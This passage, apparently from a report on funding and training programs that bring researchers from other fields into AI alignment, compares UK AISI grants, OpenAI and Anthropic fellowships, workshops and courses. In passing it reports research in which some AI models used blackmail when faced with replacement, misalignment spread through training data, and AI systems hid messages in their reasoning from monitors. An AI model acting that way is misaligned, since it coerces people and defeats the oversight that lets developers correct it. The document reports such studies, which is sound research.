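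UK AISI has made two other calls, with grants of up to £200,000. *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants for protecting infrastructure and institutions, such as hospitals and financial markets, as they come to depend on AI. That program explicitly aimed to encourage collaboration across disciplines, but it is more about AI safety in the wider sense than about alignment. The Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, covers AI security and misuse. According to *Grants*, proposals to the fund should offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", a condition that any funder could borrow.

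### Choices in the design of a call

A funder first has to decide whether to publish a list of problems or issue an open invitation. A list helps outsiders who have a method but don't know where alignment researchers are stuck. However, it takes experts a long time to write, goes out of date, and may put off someone with a better idea. An open invitation avoids these drawbacks but favors people who already know the field. UK AISI published a detailed list and let applicants ignore it, which seems the best choice for a funder that has the resources to write such a list.

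Outsiders also have to hear about the call. In August 2025, Irving advertised the fund and an invitation-only conference on a forum for users of Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs (Irving 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*). He said he was looking for experts in complexity theory, software verification and other areas, "including people who have not worked in the space before". The first reply was "Curious. Why complexity theory?", which Irving could answer with a link to the page of problems.

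A short first stage limits how much work people waste on an unfamiliar funder. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI asked for up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on results and timing, and 200 on the budget, plus five earlier publications. A professor could write that in a few days, but applications were open from 30 July to 10 September, when many academics are away. UK AISI planned to tell applicants its final decisions by 19 November 2025, but the public announcements came in February 2026. It gave no individual feedback to applicants rejected at the first stage, which saved time but left several hundred teams that had just shown an interest in alignment without advice on how to improve.

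UK AISI then assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an expert who spent three or four weeks helping to improve the proposal. An outsider may have a good method but misunderstand what alignment researchers need, and the sponsor can correct this before the project starts. This takes a lot of expert time. At one day a week per proposal, 101 proposals would take at least 300 working days. Sponsors also become attached to projects they helped shape. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI explains that it kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias".

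The final reviewers should come from both alignment and the applicant's own field. An alignment researcher may not know that economists proved a proposed theorem 20 years ago, and an economist may not notice that a proposal assumes something false about how AI systems learn. The advisers who guide the direction of UK AISI's fund come from fields including cryptography, psychology, machine learning and alignment. None of the seven it names is an economist, although economists won at least two grants. UK AISI has not said which fields the reviewers of individual proposals came from.

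Rules about costs and eligibility can deter some of the newcomers a call is meant to attract. UK AISI welcomed applicants who were "just beginning to explore" alignment, but it did not fund training because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. A physicist could therefore use the grant to hire a machine-learning postdoc but not to take a course. UK AISI also warned career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of relevant work. The lead applicant had to have an employment contract for the length of the grant, which ruled out most PhD students. Independent researchers could apply, and UK AISI might find an organization to manage their money. It paid grants monthly in arrears, which is easy for a university to handle but may be hard for a small nonprofit.

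These rules favor established academics who can lead a team. That may be sensible for grants of up to £1 million, but a funder that wants to attract researchers earlier in their careers should offer smaller grants and pay for training.

### Relabelled work

Relabelled work is research that a team would have done anyway, described in new terms to fit a grant call. It may be good research, but the funder gains little because the money doesn't change what anyone studies.

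Reviewers can easily favor existing projects by accident. UK AISI's reviewers judged whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. A team that has already done half the work will look stronger on feasibility and delivery than a newcomer with a new question. A skilled writer can also make an old project sound relevant in 500 words. UK AISI rejected exact copies of earlier applications, but that rule doesn't exclude an old project with a new title.

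A call of this kind exists to bring in methods from other fields, so familiar methods don't prove that an applicant has just relabelled old work. Bergemann and Morris have worked on mechanism design for decades. Their 2026 paper uses many of the same tools, but it changes the problem in ways that matter for AI. In most economic models, an employer has to pay for good behavior with real money. The reward in AI training is only a number, so a designer can raise it without limit at no cost, which allows arrangements that no employer could afford.

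Silverstein and Ganguli's project is harder to judge from the outside. Silverstein helped develop its central method, a training algorithm called Energy Conserving Descent whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. Part of the grant will pay for tests of whether the algorithm works at scale and whether a technical change makes it faster and better, which would interest anyone who trains AI models. Another part will pay for tests of whether researchers can use the algorithm's predictability to steer training away from misaligned solutions. A reviewer who wanted to be sure the grant funded alignment research would ask how much of the time and money goes to the work on steering.

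Reviewers can ask whether a proposal applies the applicants' expertise to an alignment problem or only renames their current project. Suppose a research group works on watermarks, hidden signals that identify a text as AI-generated. It could submit its current project under a new title, or it could use what it knows to study whether AI systems can hide messages in their own written reasoning. UK AISI lists hidden messages among its problems for cryptographers and notes that the subject is related to watermarking.

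| Question | Relabelled proposal | Proposal with a new problem |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong with an AI system? | People cannot tell who wrote a text | A system hides its plans from the people who monitor its reasoning |
| How does this differ from your last five papers? | It uses a larger set of texts | We used to make hidden signals survive editing; now we want edits that destroy them |
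| Which usual assumption might fail? | None | Whoever adds a watermark wants the detector to find it; a misaligned system does not |
| Who would act differently because of the result? | "AI developers" | A company that rewords a model's reasoning to remove hidden messages would learn how much still gets through |
| What will you do without the grant? | The same project, more slowly | Carry on with watermarks |

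The question about assumptions is probably the hardest to answer just by adding alignment terms. UK AISI gives an example from learning theory, which usually treats a system's rare mistakes as random, although a capable misaligned system might choose when to make them. A learning theorist who explains what follows from this has started on a new problem, but a proposal that never mentions it may be existing work with a new title.

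Applicants can give false answers, especially about what they would do without the money. Reviewers can check some answers against the five earlier publications and any additional funding, which UK AISI requires applicants to declare. The funder can also check after the award. UK AISI ties its monthly payments to milestones and usually holds a monthly call with each project. If the milestones cover only the watermarks, the group can meet all of them without starting on the hidden messages, so at least the first milestone should concern the new problem.

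## Grants and fellowships paid for by AI companies

AI companies can offer newcomers to alignment months of work with their own researchers and a job at the end, which government funds usually cannot. But these companies also sell the systems being studied, and they can end a program quickly. OpenAI, for example, closed the team behind its best-known grant program five months after announcing the grants.

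### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in mid-2023 to study how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It pledged the team 20% of the company's computing power over four years, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). In December 2023, OpenAI announced *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million program with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* pointed out that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, so OpenAI may have paid $5 million or less.

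OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half of it a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. OpenAI promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline, compared with ten weeks at the later Alignment Project.

Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI was actively looking for people who wanted to try it for the first time. It made no such offer to people without a background in machine learning. OpenAI addressed the announcement to "the ML research community" and individual researchers, and the topics came from the kind of work the team already did. They included weak-to-strong generalization (what a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor), interpretability, and scalable oversight (using AI systems to help people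 check the work of other AI systems). The debate experiments show that psychologists, whom OpenAI did not invite, could have contributed to research on oversight.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of winners, the number of applications or the share of grantees who were new to alignment. The best clue comes from one of the winners, the University of Oxford, whose *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) put the acceptance rate below 2%. At that rate, 20 awards would mean more than 1,000 applications, and 50 awards more than 2,500. The acceptance rate in The Alignment Project's first round was much higher, at 7.5%.

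The Oxford grant went to Philip Torr, a professor of computer vision and machine learning whose group already worked on AI safety. It pays for a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff, to study the internal reasoning of language models. Everyone on the team works in engineering or computer science. One award is weak evidence about the others, but this one fits the wording of the call.

Without a list of grants, nobody outside OpenAI can tally the grantees' publications. A funder can easily avoid this problem by publishing each grantee's name, home field and project, and by asking grantees to name the grant in their papers.

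OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". At least one grant survived. Oxford announced its award six months later and still expected to do the work. The grantees had probably lost the people at OpenAI most likely to use their results, since Leike and Sutskever had contributed to the original announcement. OpenAI does not seem to have run a second round of grants.

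### OpenAI's programs in 2026

In early 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project to pay for outside research that OpenAI does not choose. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* justifies the gift by saying that the company's own researchers can do work that needs its most advanced models and a great deal of computing power, while outsiders can test different assumptions and develop theory that would still be useful if today's methods stopped working. OpenAI concedes that AI companies have no advantage in many kinds of inquiry.

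This gift has probably done more for people outside machine learning than the Fast Grants did. The fund had already attracted economists and others from outside the field, and OpenAI's money let it accept more of the proposals its reviewers had vetted. OpenAI says it had no influence on the selection.

OpenAI (2026) also started the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor at OpenAI. They can work remotely or at the Berkeley offices of Constellation, an AI safety research center. Each fellow must produce something substantial, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems). OpenAI welcomes applicants from social science and human-computer interaction as well as computer science, but is most interested in work that is "empirically grounded, technically strong".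 The fellowship is just over halfway through, so it is too early to judge the fellows' work.

The Next Web reports that OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media a few hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation into the company's treatment of its safety teams. OpenAI had already closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The Next Web objected that the fellowship keeps safety researchers at a distance from the company and does not rebuild what OpenAI had dismantled. The timing proves little, since a five-month fellowship takes more than a few hours to plan, but the objection is sound. OpenAI's fellows have no access to its internal systems, so they cannot examine a model before its release or warn the company about what they find.

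### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic has published much more about its results. Its Fellows Program grew out of about a dozen projects that its researchers completed with outside collaborators in one year, including the 2024 study of human judges and persuasive AI debaters. Anthropic designed the 2025 pilot mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety. It aimed for every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. It has since shortened the program from six months to four.

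Anthropic reports in its call for the January 2027 cohort that more than 200 fellows have taken part in its fellowship. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at Anthropic. If both percentages apply to all 200 fellows, at least 130 published and at least 70 took those jobs.

Other pages give higher figures. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* repeats a statement that over 80% of fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers, and Anthropic says in a job advertisement that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. These numbers don't prove that the program has got worse, because recent fellows have had less time to publish and some people turn down offers.

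Some of the published work is plainly alignment research. In one project, fellows had a model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers, and the second model developed the same preference. Misaligned behavior spread in the same way, even after the fellows filtered the data, but only if both models were built on the same base model. This matters because developers often train new models on the output of older ones. In another project, fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict of goals, some models from several developers took harmful actions, including blackmail.

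Other projects are closer to Anthropic's business. One fellow found a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from only a handful of examples. Anthropic made this method a key part of the protections it uses when releasing its more capable models. The work reduces misuse, but Anthropic would have needed something like it anyway.

The program admits people from other fields. Anthropic mentions successful fellows from physics and mathematics, though it doesn't say how many came from each. Applicants don't need a PhD, publications or experience in machine learning. The main technical requirement is strong Python programming, according to USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from a university careers office. That suits a physicist who writes simulations but excludes most philosophers and lawyers. The January 2027 cohort also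 has tracks in economics and policy, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and the performance of machine-learning systems, so applicants who want to do alignment research have to choose their track carefully.

Anthropic clearly benefits from the fellowship. In a 2025 advertisement for a program lead, it credited the fellowship and similar collaborations with most of its recent research papers and most new hires to its Alignment Science team. The benefit to the wider field is harder to judge. Applicants who win these very competitive places might well have found another way into alignment, and Anthropic does not say how many fellows went on to do safety work elsewhere.

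### The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship

Anthropic's fellowship for philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, policy scholars and lawyers will run its first cohort from 12 January to 8 May 2027 and pay each fellow $100,000 to $167,000. Fellows need experience with Claude and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but do not need to have trained a model.

The timetable is difficult for anyone who teaches, because the fellowship is full-time and takes up most of an American spring semester. Anthropic planned to make offers by 20 November, less than eight weeks before the start. *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic* (Crawford, 2026) publicized the call on a blog for law professors only twelve days before applications closed. A recent PhD graduate can probably free up a spring more easily than a professor can. Anthropic also does not sponsor visas for these fellows, so most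 scholars outside the United States cannot take part.

One of the fellows' main tasks is to build tests and training environments. A training environment is a collection of tasks with a way to score the answers. The model tries each task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. For example, an economist might invent data on wages and jobs with a known effect built in, then ask Claude to estimate that effect. Training on many such problems should make Claude a better economist, which customers would pay for, but it would not necessarily make Claude more honest or easier to control.

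Work of this kind plausibly helps alignment indirectly. Anthropic lists AI safety among the subjects whose important questions have no single checkable answer. If researchers hand over part of alignment research to AI systems, those systems will have to recognize good arguments, and so far they do it badly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), which came out of the Fellows Program, had models pick one safety proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang (November 2026) repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, where two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it. A philosopher who could improve this skill in AI systems would help alignment researchers, but would also help people who want to make those systems more powerful.

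How much a project contributes to alignment therefore depends on its details. The table lists the five sample projects in Anthropic's advertisement, with a suggested version of each that would study alignment directly.

| Sample project | What it would mostly improve | A version aimed at alignment |
|---|---|---|
| A philosopher writes hard cases in ethics or the theory of rational belief | Claude's reasoning about values and evidence | Test whether Claude changes its verdict when a user hints at the answer they want |
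| A cognitive scientist writes tasks on designing experiments and comparing models | Claude as a research assistant | Find out which of Claude's mistakes human reviewers tend to miss |
| An economist writes modelling problems with known answers | Claude as an economist | Reward impressive results and count how often Claude hides a weak assumption to get them |
| A policy scholar writes cost-benefit tasks with expert scoring guides | Claude as a policy analyst | Test whether Claude goes easier on policies that favor its developer |
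| A legal scholar builds datasets of law relevant to AI policy | Claude's knowledge of that law | Test whether Claude follows an instruction that would break the law |

The philosopher's project is the closest to alignment as it stands, because Claude has to make judgments about values whenever its instructions don't cover a situation. The economist's is the furthest from it. Anthropic discusses possible projects with applicants late in the selection process, so an applicant can ask what the company will do with the finished environment. If the company will only use it to train the next Claude, the fellow is doing well-paid product development.

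### What companies can offer

Most company programs don't give fellows access to models that nobody else can study, although people often defend the programs on that ground. OpenAI's fellows receive credits to use its models through the same API as paying customers. Anthropic's Fellows mainly work with public APIs and with models that anyone can download. A university researcher with enough money could run many of the same experiments. The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship promises internal evaluation tools, but its fellows are the least likely to want to look inside a model.

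The need for computing is a stronger argument for company funding. Anthropic spends about $15,000 a month on computing for each fellow, or $60,000 over four months. The Fast Grants gave graduate students $75,000 for a year of computing and all other research costs. Few philosophy or law departments could pay either amount.

Companies also have mentors who know which problems developers currently face, and they can apply results quickly, as Anthropic did with the jailbreak defense. The jobs may matter most to someone leaving a secure career, because a program that hires more than a third of its fellows reduces the risk that keeps many academics from moving. In return, the company can assess each candidate at length before making an offer.

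### Topics, independence and sudden closure

A company pays for research it wants. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas that fit the company's priorities, and the fellows choose among them and help shape them. This gives a newcomer a feasible project but makes them less likely to pursue an idea that nobody at Anthropic has had. OpenAI has argued that the field needs ideas that do not fit any one organization's plans. That need is a good reason to give money to an independent fund.

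Company money can also affect research that contains no errors. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* points out that philosophers with ties to industry may neglect important questions, dwell on weak objections or draw stronger conclusions than their arguments support. Readers who check the argument still cannot see what the author left out. The essay also draws on *The Misinformation Age*, in which the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall describe how industries pay for accurate but misleading research. Even if a product does some harm, a few sound studies will by chance find no harm. A company that keeps funding the researchers who got those results can mislead the public without anyone faking data.

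In June 2026 Anthropic promised an initial $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*. That is more than five times the size of The Alignment Project, although the money is not for alignment research. In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, O'Connor (2026) asks what harm such funding will do to the social sciences, which are so short of funds that they can hardly refuse it. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) calls on researchers to be more open about industry funding and to encourage work that does not depend on it.

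Fellows funded by AI companies can still publish unfavorable findings. The blackmail experiment embarrassed much of the industry, including Anthropic's competitors. A finding that hurt only the company that paid for it would be a harder test of a fellow's freedom to publish, and outsiders would not hear of it if the company held it back. A fellow therefore has good reason to ask, before accepting a place, who can delay or stop publication, and to get the answer in writing.

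Closure is the easiest of these risks to reduce. A company can pay the whole grant at the start, or have an outside body administer it so that it continues after a reorganization. Companies can also fund research together, as they do through the AI Safety Fund, which is overseen by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total. One paid Apollo Research, a safety organization, to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and another paid the California Institute of Technology to work on detecting biological threats. A joint fund would not end if one company's safety team left, but its topics may still reflect what the industry finds convenient.

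### Whether to work with the companies at all

Some critics think that people who care about safety should not work for AI companies on any terms. On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged researchers who prioritize safety to leave the companies that build the most advanced systems (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). He argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of releasing the next model. He conceded that there were "real reasons" to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack.

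Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to try to build AI systems that are safe by design. He told his readers that it needed people like them. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. His recruiting does not make his argument wrong, and it meant he could offer readers an alternative. However, LawZero is not wholly separate from company money, because it also holds a grant from The Alignment Project, which OpenAI helps to fund.

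In *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), Scott Alexander (2026) criticized the general position that safety-minded staff must resign and raise the alarm. He would prefer a global pause in AI development, but wants a plan in case there is none. In that plan, the leading safety-minded companies stop shortly before building superintelligence and use whatever lead they have over their rivals to do alignment research. They could do this only if they still had good alignment teams.

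Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that public resignations do work. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objected that Alexander's plan amounts in practice to the familiar argument that the good side must build dangerous AI before the bad side does. The plan depends on a company giving up its lead when that lead is most valuable. Joe Benton (2026), who left Anthropic for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, gives a reason to doubt that a company would do this. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

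In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) made a more practical case for taking the jobs, arguing that if a worried engineer turns down a post at Anthropic, someone equally able but unworried will take it. The worried engineer would choose better research and have more influence, and could later resign in protest to greater effect.

This reasoning applies less well to people from other disciplines. Many engineers could fill an engineering post, but perhaps only a handful of legal philosophers can build a good test of legal reasoning. If one of them refuses, the company may have to do without the test, so both the benefit and the harm of taking part are larger. A visitor on a four-month contract also has little influence over a company's decisions. Bengio's objection is therefore strongest against a fellowship that mainly makes a model more capable, and much weaker against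 a grant like Oxford's, which pays a student to study language models at a university.

Halberstadt advises people who do join to say publicly beforehand what would make them leave. Before the contract starts, a fellow could do the same on a smaller scale by agreeing with the mentor on which uses of the work would end the project.

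## Introducing academics to alignment through workshops and short courses

A four-month contract is a large commitment for an academic who has never met an alignment researcher. A workshop takes only a few days, often at a conference they would have attended anyway, and a taught course takes about a month.

In a few days, newcomers can learn the main terms, discuss their objections with alignment researchers, and find out whether the subject interests them. In a month, they can also work through proofs and run small experiments. Neither format leaves much time for research. The debate experiments at New York University, for example, took about a year. Attending also doesn't change which papers a participant's home department counts. At best, some participants will go on to apply for a grant or arrange a longer visit, and others will learn that the work doesn't suit them before they commit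 more time to it.

### Workshops inside a discipline's own venue

Artificial-life researchers try to recreate the processes of living systems in software, robots and chemistry. They already study autonomy and goal-directed behavior, so Rory Greig (2023), then at DeepMind, thought they might be interested in alignment. Greig organized an alignment workshop at the field's 2023 conference in Sapporo, Japan, with Simon McGregor and Chris Buckley of the University of Sussex. According to ALIFE 2023's *Workshops* (2023), the organizers wanted to introduce the main concepts of alignment and help researchers from the two fields meet.

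One speaker was John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who studies agents. The stated goal of Wentworth's *Talk: AI would be a lot less alarming if we understood agents* (2023) is to "nerd-snipe" the audience, slang for giving people a problem so interesting that they can't leave it alone. This is easier to do in a single talk than teaching a field.

The organizers do not seem to have published attendance figures or results for the workshop. They also ran a paper session, and Greig's *Call for submissions* (2023) particularly encouraged AI safety researchers to take part and offered a $500 prize for the best presentation. ALIFE 2023's *Preface* (2023) lists four talks and two posters in this session. McGregor gave one of the talks, on whether ChatGPT is really disembodied, and Nora Ammann, the founder of PIBBSS, co-wrote one of the posters. At least two of the six contributions therefore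 came from people already involved, so the session is weak evidence of recruitment.

Dardaman (2023) wrote in *Controlling creations*, an account of the conference's last day, that researchers there were "not talking much" about keeping their creations under control, although the field's own proceedings had warned in 1991 of a disaster. The workshop took place that day, which left participants little time to continue talking in person.

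The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, in Berkeley, can give academics more time through its semester-long programs. In April 2025, as part of a semester on language models, it held a five-day workshop on safety with IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium. IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* (2025) lists four organizers, including Yoshua Bengio and Umesh Vazirani, a leading complexity theorist at Berkeley.

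The speakers included Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer, and Georgios Piliouras, who presented games for AI debate, but many of the others were machine-learning researchers. The talks are online. IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) reports that the consortium paid for 32 professors and students from across Canada to attend. It doesn't give the total attendance or list any papers or collaborations that came out of the week. IVADO followed the workshop with a semester on AI agents that fall.

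Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI also spoke at the workshop. The institute opened its grant call, The Alignment Project, at the end of July, so a theorist who left Berkeley in April wanting to start a project would have had to wait three months to apply.

In June 2026, theorists held a three-day workshop at STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. STOC 2026's *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* (2026) argues that AI developers have largely ignored theorists' work, even though cryptography, learning theory and social choice theory (the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences) already provide practical tools. The organizers do not seem to have published attendance figures or results.

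The STOC program also shows a risk of holding workshops at a discipline's own conference. One of its main questions is how to detect AI-generated content, which is a good problem for cryptographers but has little to do with alignment. Hosts naturally choose topics close to their colleagues' existing work, so a workshop can be well attended without drawing anyone into alignment research.

### ILIAD, the field's own conference

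ILIAD is a yearly conference on the mathematical side of alignment, run by the organization Iliad. It began in 2024 at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. Iliad's *Announcing ILIAD* (2024) listed the mathematician Daniel Murfet and the physicist James Crutchfield among the speakers.

Computational mechanics, which Crutchfield helped develop, is a good example of a method that carries over from another field. It is a theory of how to predict a process when part of it is hidden. Suppose a machine switches between three hidden states and emits a symbol each time. The best predictor keeps track of how likely each state is, given the symbols so far. These three probabilities can be plotted as a point inside a triangle, and as more symbols arrive, the points form a pattern that can be calculated in advance. Researchers trained neural networks to predict such symbols and found the same pattern inside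 the networks. Because of the theory, they knew what to look for, which interpretability researchers seldom do. A physicist who attends the conference can meet the people doing this work, though the conference didn't cause it.

About 120 people attended the ILIAD conference in 2024, and nine workshop papers appeared in its first proceedings. Iliad's *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) acknowledges that publication took more than eight months and that people often reviewed work outside their expertise, because the editors randomly assigned two papers to each author. For the next issue, the editors aimed to finish within two months and planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They let authors publish the same work elsewhere, so a mathematician could still send a paper to a mathematics journal.

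The editors also wrote that some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy, ignore earlier literature and reinvent known results. Some alignment researchers, in turn, think academics are slow, too concerned with credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. The editors found "substantial truth" in many of these complaints. Organizers can expect to hear them at any workshop that brings the two groups together.

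Iliad planned for more than 100 people at ILIAD2 (*Announcing ILIAD2*, 2025) and for 150 to 200 at its August 2026 meeting. Iliad does not seem to have published final attendance or results for either meeting, or the share of newcomers at any of its three meetings. Tickets are free, and Iliad helps some people with travel and accommodation.

In 2024 the ILIAD conference combined prepared tracks with sessions that participants proposed and led. The two later announcements mention only participant-led sessions. This format suits people who already have something to present, but newcomers may find it hard to know which sessions to attend. ILIAD probably works better as a second meeting for people who became interested in alignment elsewhere.

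### The Iliad Intensive

The Iliad Intensive is a full-time course in alignment for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. It resembles ARENA, the course for engineers, but has more mathematics and less coding. Iliad's *What is the Iliad Intensive?* describes four weeks of classes, from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, with a new subject each day. A professor would usually have to attend outside term. Students receive $5,000 toward travel and housing.

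Iliad released the materials from the first course, held in London in April 2026. The prerequisites are linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory, some theoretical computer science and some deep learning. The syllabus has five parts:

- **Alignment:** what the problem is, how AI companies approach it, and how a system can learn a goal from human choices.
- **Learning:** why neural networks learn as well as they do, how training changes them, and which training examples cause which behavior.
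- **Interpretability:** how to find structure inside a network, with a day on the practical skills of training one.
- **Agency:** reinforcement learning, ideal agents, agent foundations and how agents model the world.
- **Safety guarantees and their limits:** debate, hidden messages, backdoors and proofs about what a network does.

The day on learning from human choices shows how the course makes alignment accessible to mathematicians. Engineers often assume that people choose the better of two answers more reliably when the difference is larger. If answer A is better than answer B by an amount *d*, then under the usual model the chance that a person picks A is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). This is 50% when *d* = 0 and about 88% when *d* = 2. Engineers use the formula in reverse, so if people pick A 88% of the time, the engineers infer that A is better by about 2.

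Under this assumption, a system can learn what people value from enough comparisons. Students prove such a result and then examine how real people differ from the model. If raters pick A 88% of the time because they missed an error in it, the formula still gives 2, and training rewards the error. A statistician could start working on that problem without having trained a large network.

On the debate day, students prove that a judge who can do only short computations could use a debate between two perfect debaters to settle any question that a computer could answer with modest memory and unlimited time. They then study why real debaters fall short, including the problem of arguments too large to check, which made OpenAI's experiments fail.

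For reinforcement learning, students choose between proving the main theorems and writing code from ARENA's course. The day on practical skills also has two tracks, divided by experience. Organizers who expect both mathematicians and programmers could copy this arrangement.

Iliad admitted 16 of 40 applicants to the April course, or 40%, compared with 3–10% at selective full-time programs. The organizers looked mainly for mathematical expertise, and also considered research experience, general competence and motivation. They told one person who had taken undergraduate calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis that this background would probably have been enough for April. They expected more competition later, and by the fall they described selection simply as based on "estimated mathematical strength".

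That criterion makes sense for a course that is mostly proofs, but it doesn't measure other qualities that matter for research, such as judgment about which problems are important, and biologists or lawyers would have little chance of meeting it. Iliad has not said how many of the 16 students held academic posts or what they did afterwards.

Iliad reports that participants in April generally liked the course and would recommend it, but that the quality of teaching varied and some participants questioned the choice of topics. This is limited evidence, because Iliad published selected comments and no scores. A commenter added the course materials to the reading list of another fellowship, Dovetail, whose fellows "really liked" them.

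Another commenter objected to a claim about agents in the course materials. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, someone could charge it a small fee for each swap and lead it in a circle until it had lost a great deal. The materials concluded that an agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it were maximizing a single measure of value. The commenter had argued in an earlier post that this doesn't follow, because an agent might, for example, decline to rank some options and still avoid the losses. Someone replied that the point was "true and important", but defended the conclusion for many practical tasks, where people do rank every outcome. A philosopher who came across the original claim on the first morning of a workshop might well doubt the rest of the program.

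### How Iliad changed its programs in 2026

The course grew out of a six-week residency that Iliad ran with PIBBSS in London from 5 January to 13 February 2026. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* (2025) offered $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority, mainly to doctoral students and postdocs in mathematics, physics and theoretical computer science. Residents worked with a mentor and could choose from 35 suggested topics. Exceptional applicants who had to keep up an academic job could take part remotely.

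The residents had to write a research proposal, and Iliad promised to help them seek another 6 to 24 months of funding. A proposal was a sensible goal for six weeks because it takes much less time than a result and gives a resident something to do next. Iliad and PIBBSS do not seem to have published how many people took part or how many proposals were funded.

The table shows what Iliad changed after that. The last column is inference, because Iliad gave few reasons.

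| Date in 2026 | Change | Iliad's stated reason | What the organizers may have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | A month-long course and a separate three-month fellowship replace the residency | Fellows need "adequate time" to produce substantial research | Six weeks is too short to learn the field and start research |
| August | A three-week course in Berkeley, starting the Monday after ILIAD | None | People who have just attended a conference are easier to recruit, and one trip can cover both |
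| September to November | A course every month instead of every second month, with a fellowship running alongside | None | Demand was high enough, and fellows could use some of the lectures |
| October to December | Three more fellowship cohorts of 11 to 14 weeks, in London or the San Francisco Bay Area | Short timelines, and the number and quality of applicants | Good applicants outnumbered places |

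The strongest evidence is for the split into two programs, a course and a fellowship. Iliad called them an "evolution" of the residency and let strong students move from the course to the fellowship. A mathematician can now spend a month finding out whether alignment is interesting before committing to three more. The fellowship does not require a doctorate, though Iliad wants people of that standard. Iliad may still help fellows with further funding. The Effective Altruism job board mentions this help for the fall fellowship, but in a summary written by AI.

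The extra fellowships are harder to assess. Iliad (2026) announced them before the fall cohort had arrived and did not mention any results from the summer one. Anyone who expects advanced AI soon has a reason to train people quickly, but running several new cohorts at once requires several times as many good mentors. Gietelink Oldenziel, one of Iliad's organizers, wrote in 2026 that superintelligence might arrive by Christmas if AI companies kept racing. If it did, two of the three extra cohorts would finish too late, because they end in February and March 2027.

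### Two-year posts at the Fields Institute

A course can persuade a young mathematician to move into alignment, but it doesn't provide a job. To address this, Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) and the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto, offered two-year postdoctoral posts in mathematics for AI safety, paying CAD $70,000 to $90,000 a year, according to PrincInt's announcement.

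The two-year postdoc positions cover the mathematics of interpretability, including data attribution (working out which training examples caused a behavior) and the geometry of learning. Mentors come from both mathematics and AI safety. Moving into alignment this way is much less risky than taking a three-month fellowship, because postdocs have time to finish several papers and can still apply for ordinary mathematics jobs after working at a well-known mathematics institute.

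Applications closed on 31 January 2026, two weeks before the residency ended and more than two months before the first Intensive began. Residents could have applied, but the Intensive started too late for its students to apply in that round. The institute and its partner do not seem to have published how many people they hired. Organizers who want a course to lead to jobs like these should set the application deadline a month or two after the course ends.

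### A sequence for organizers

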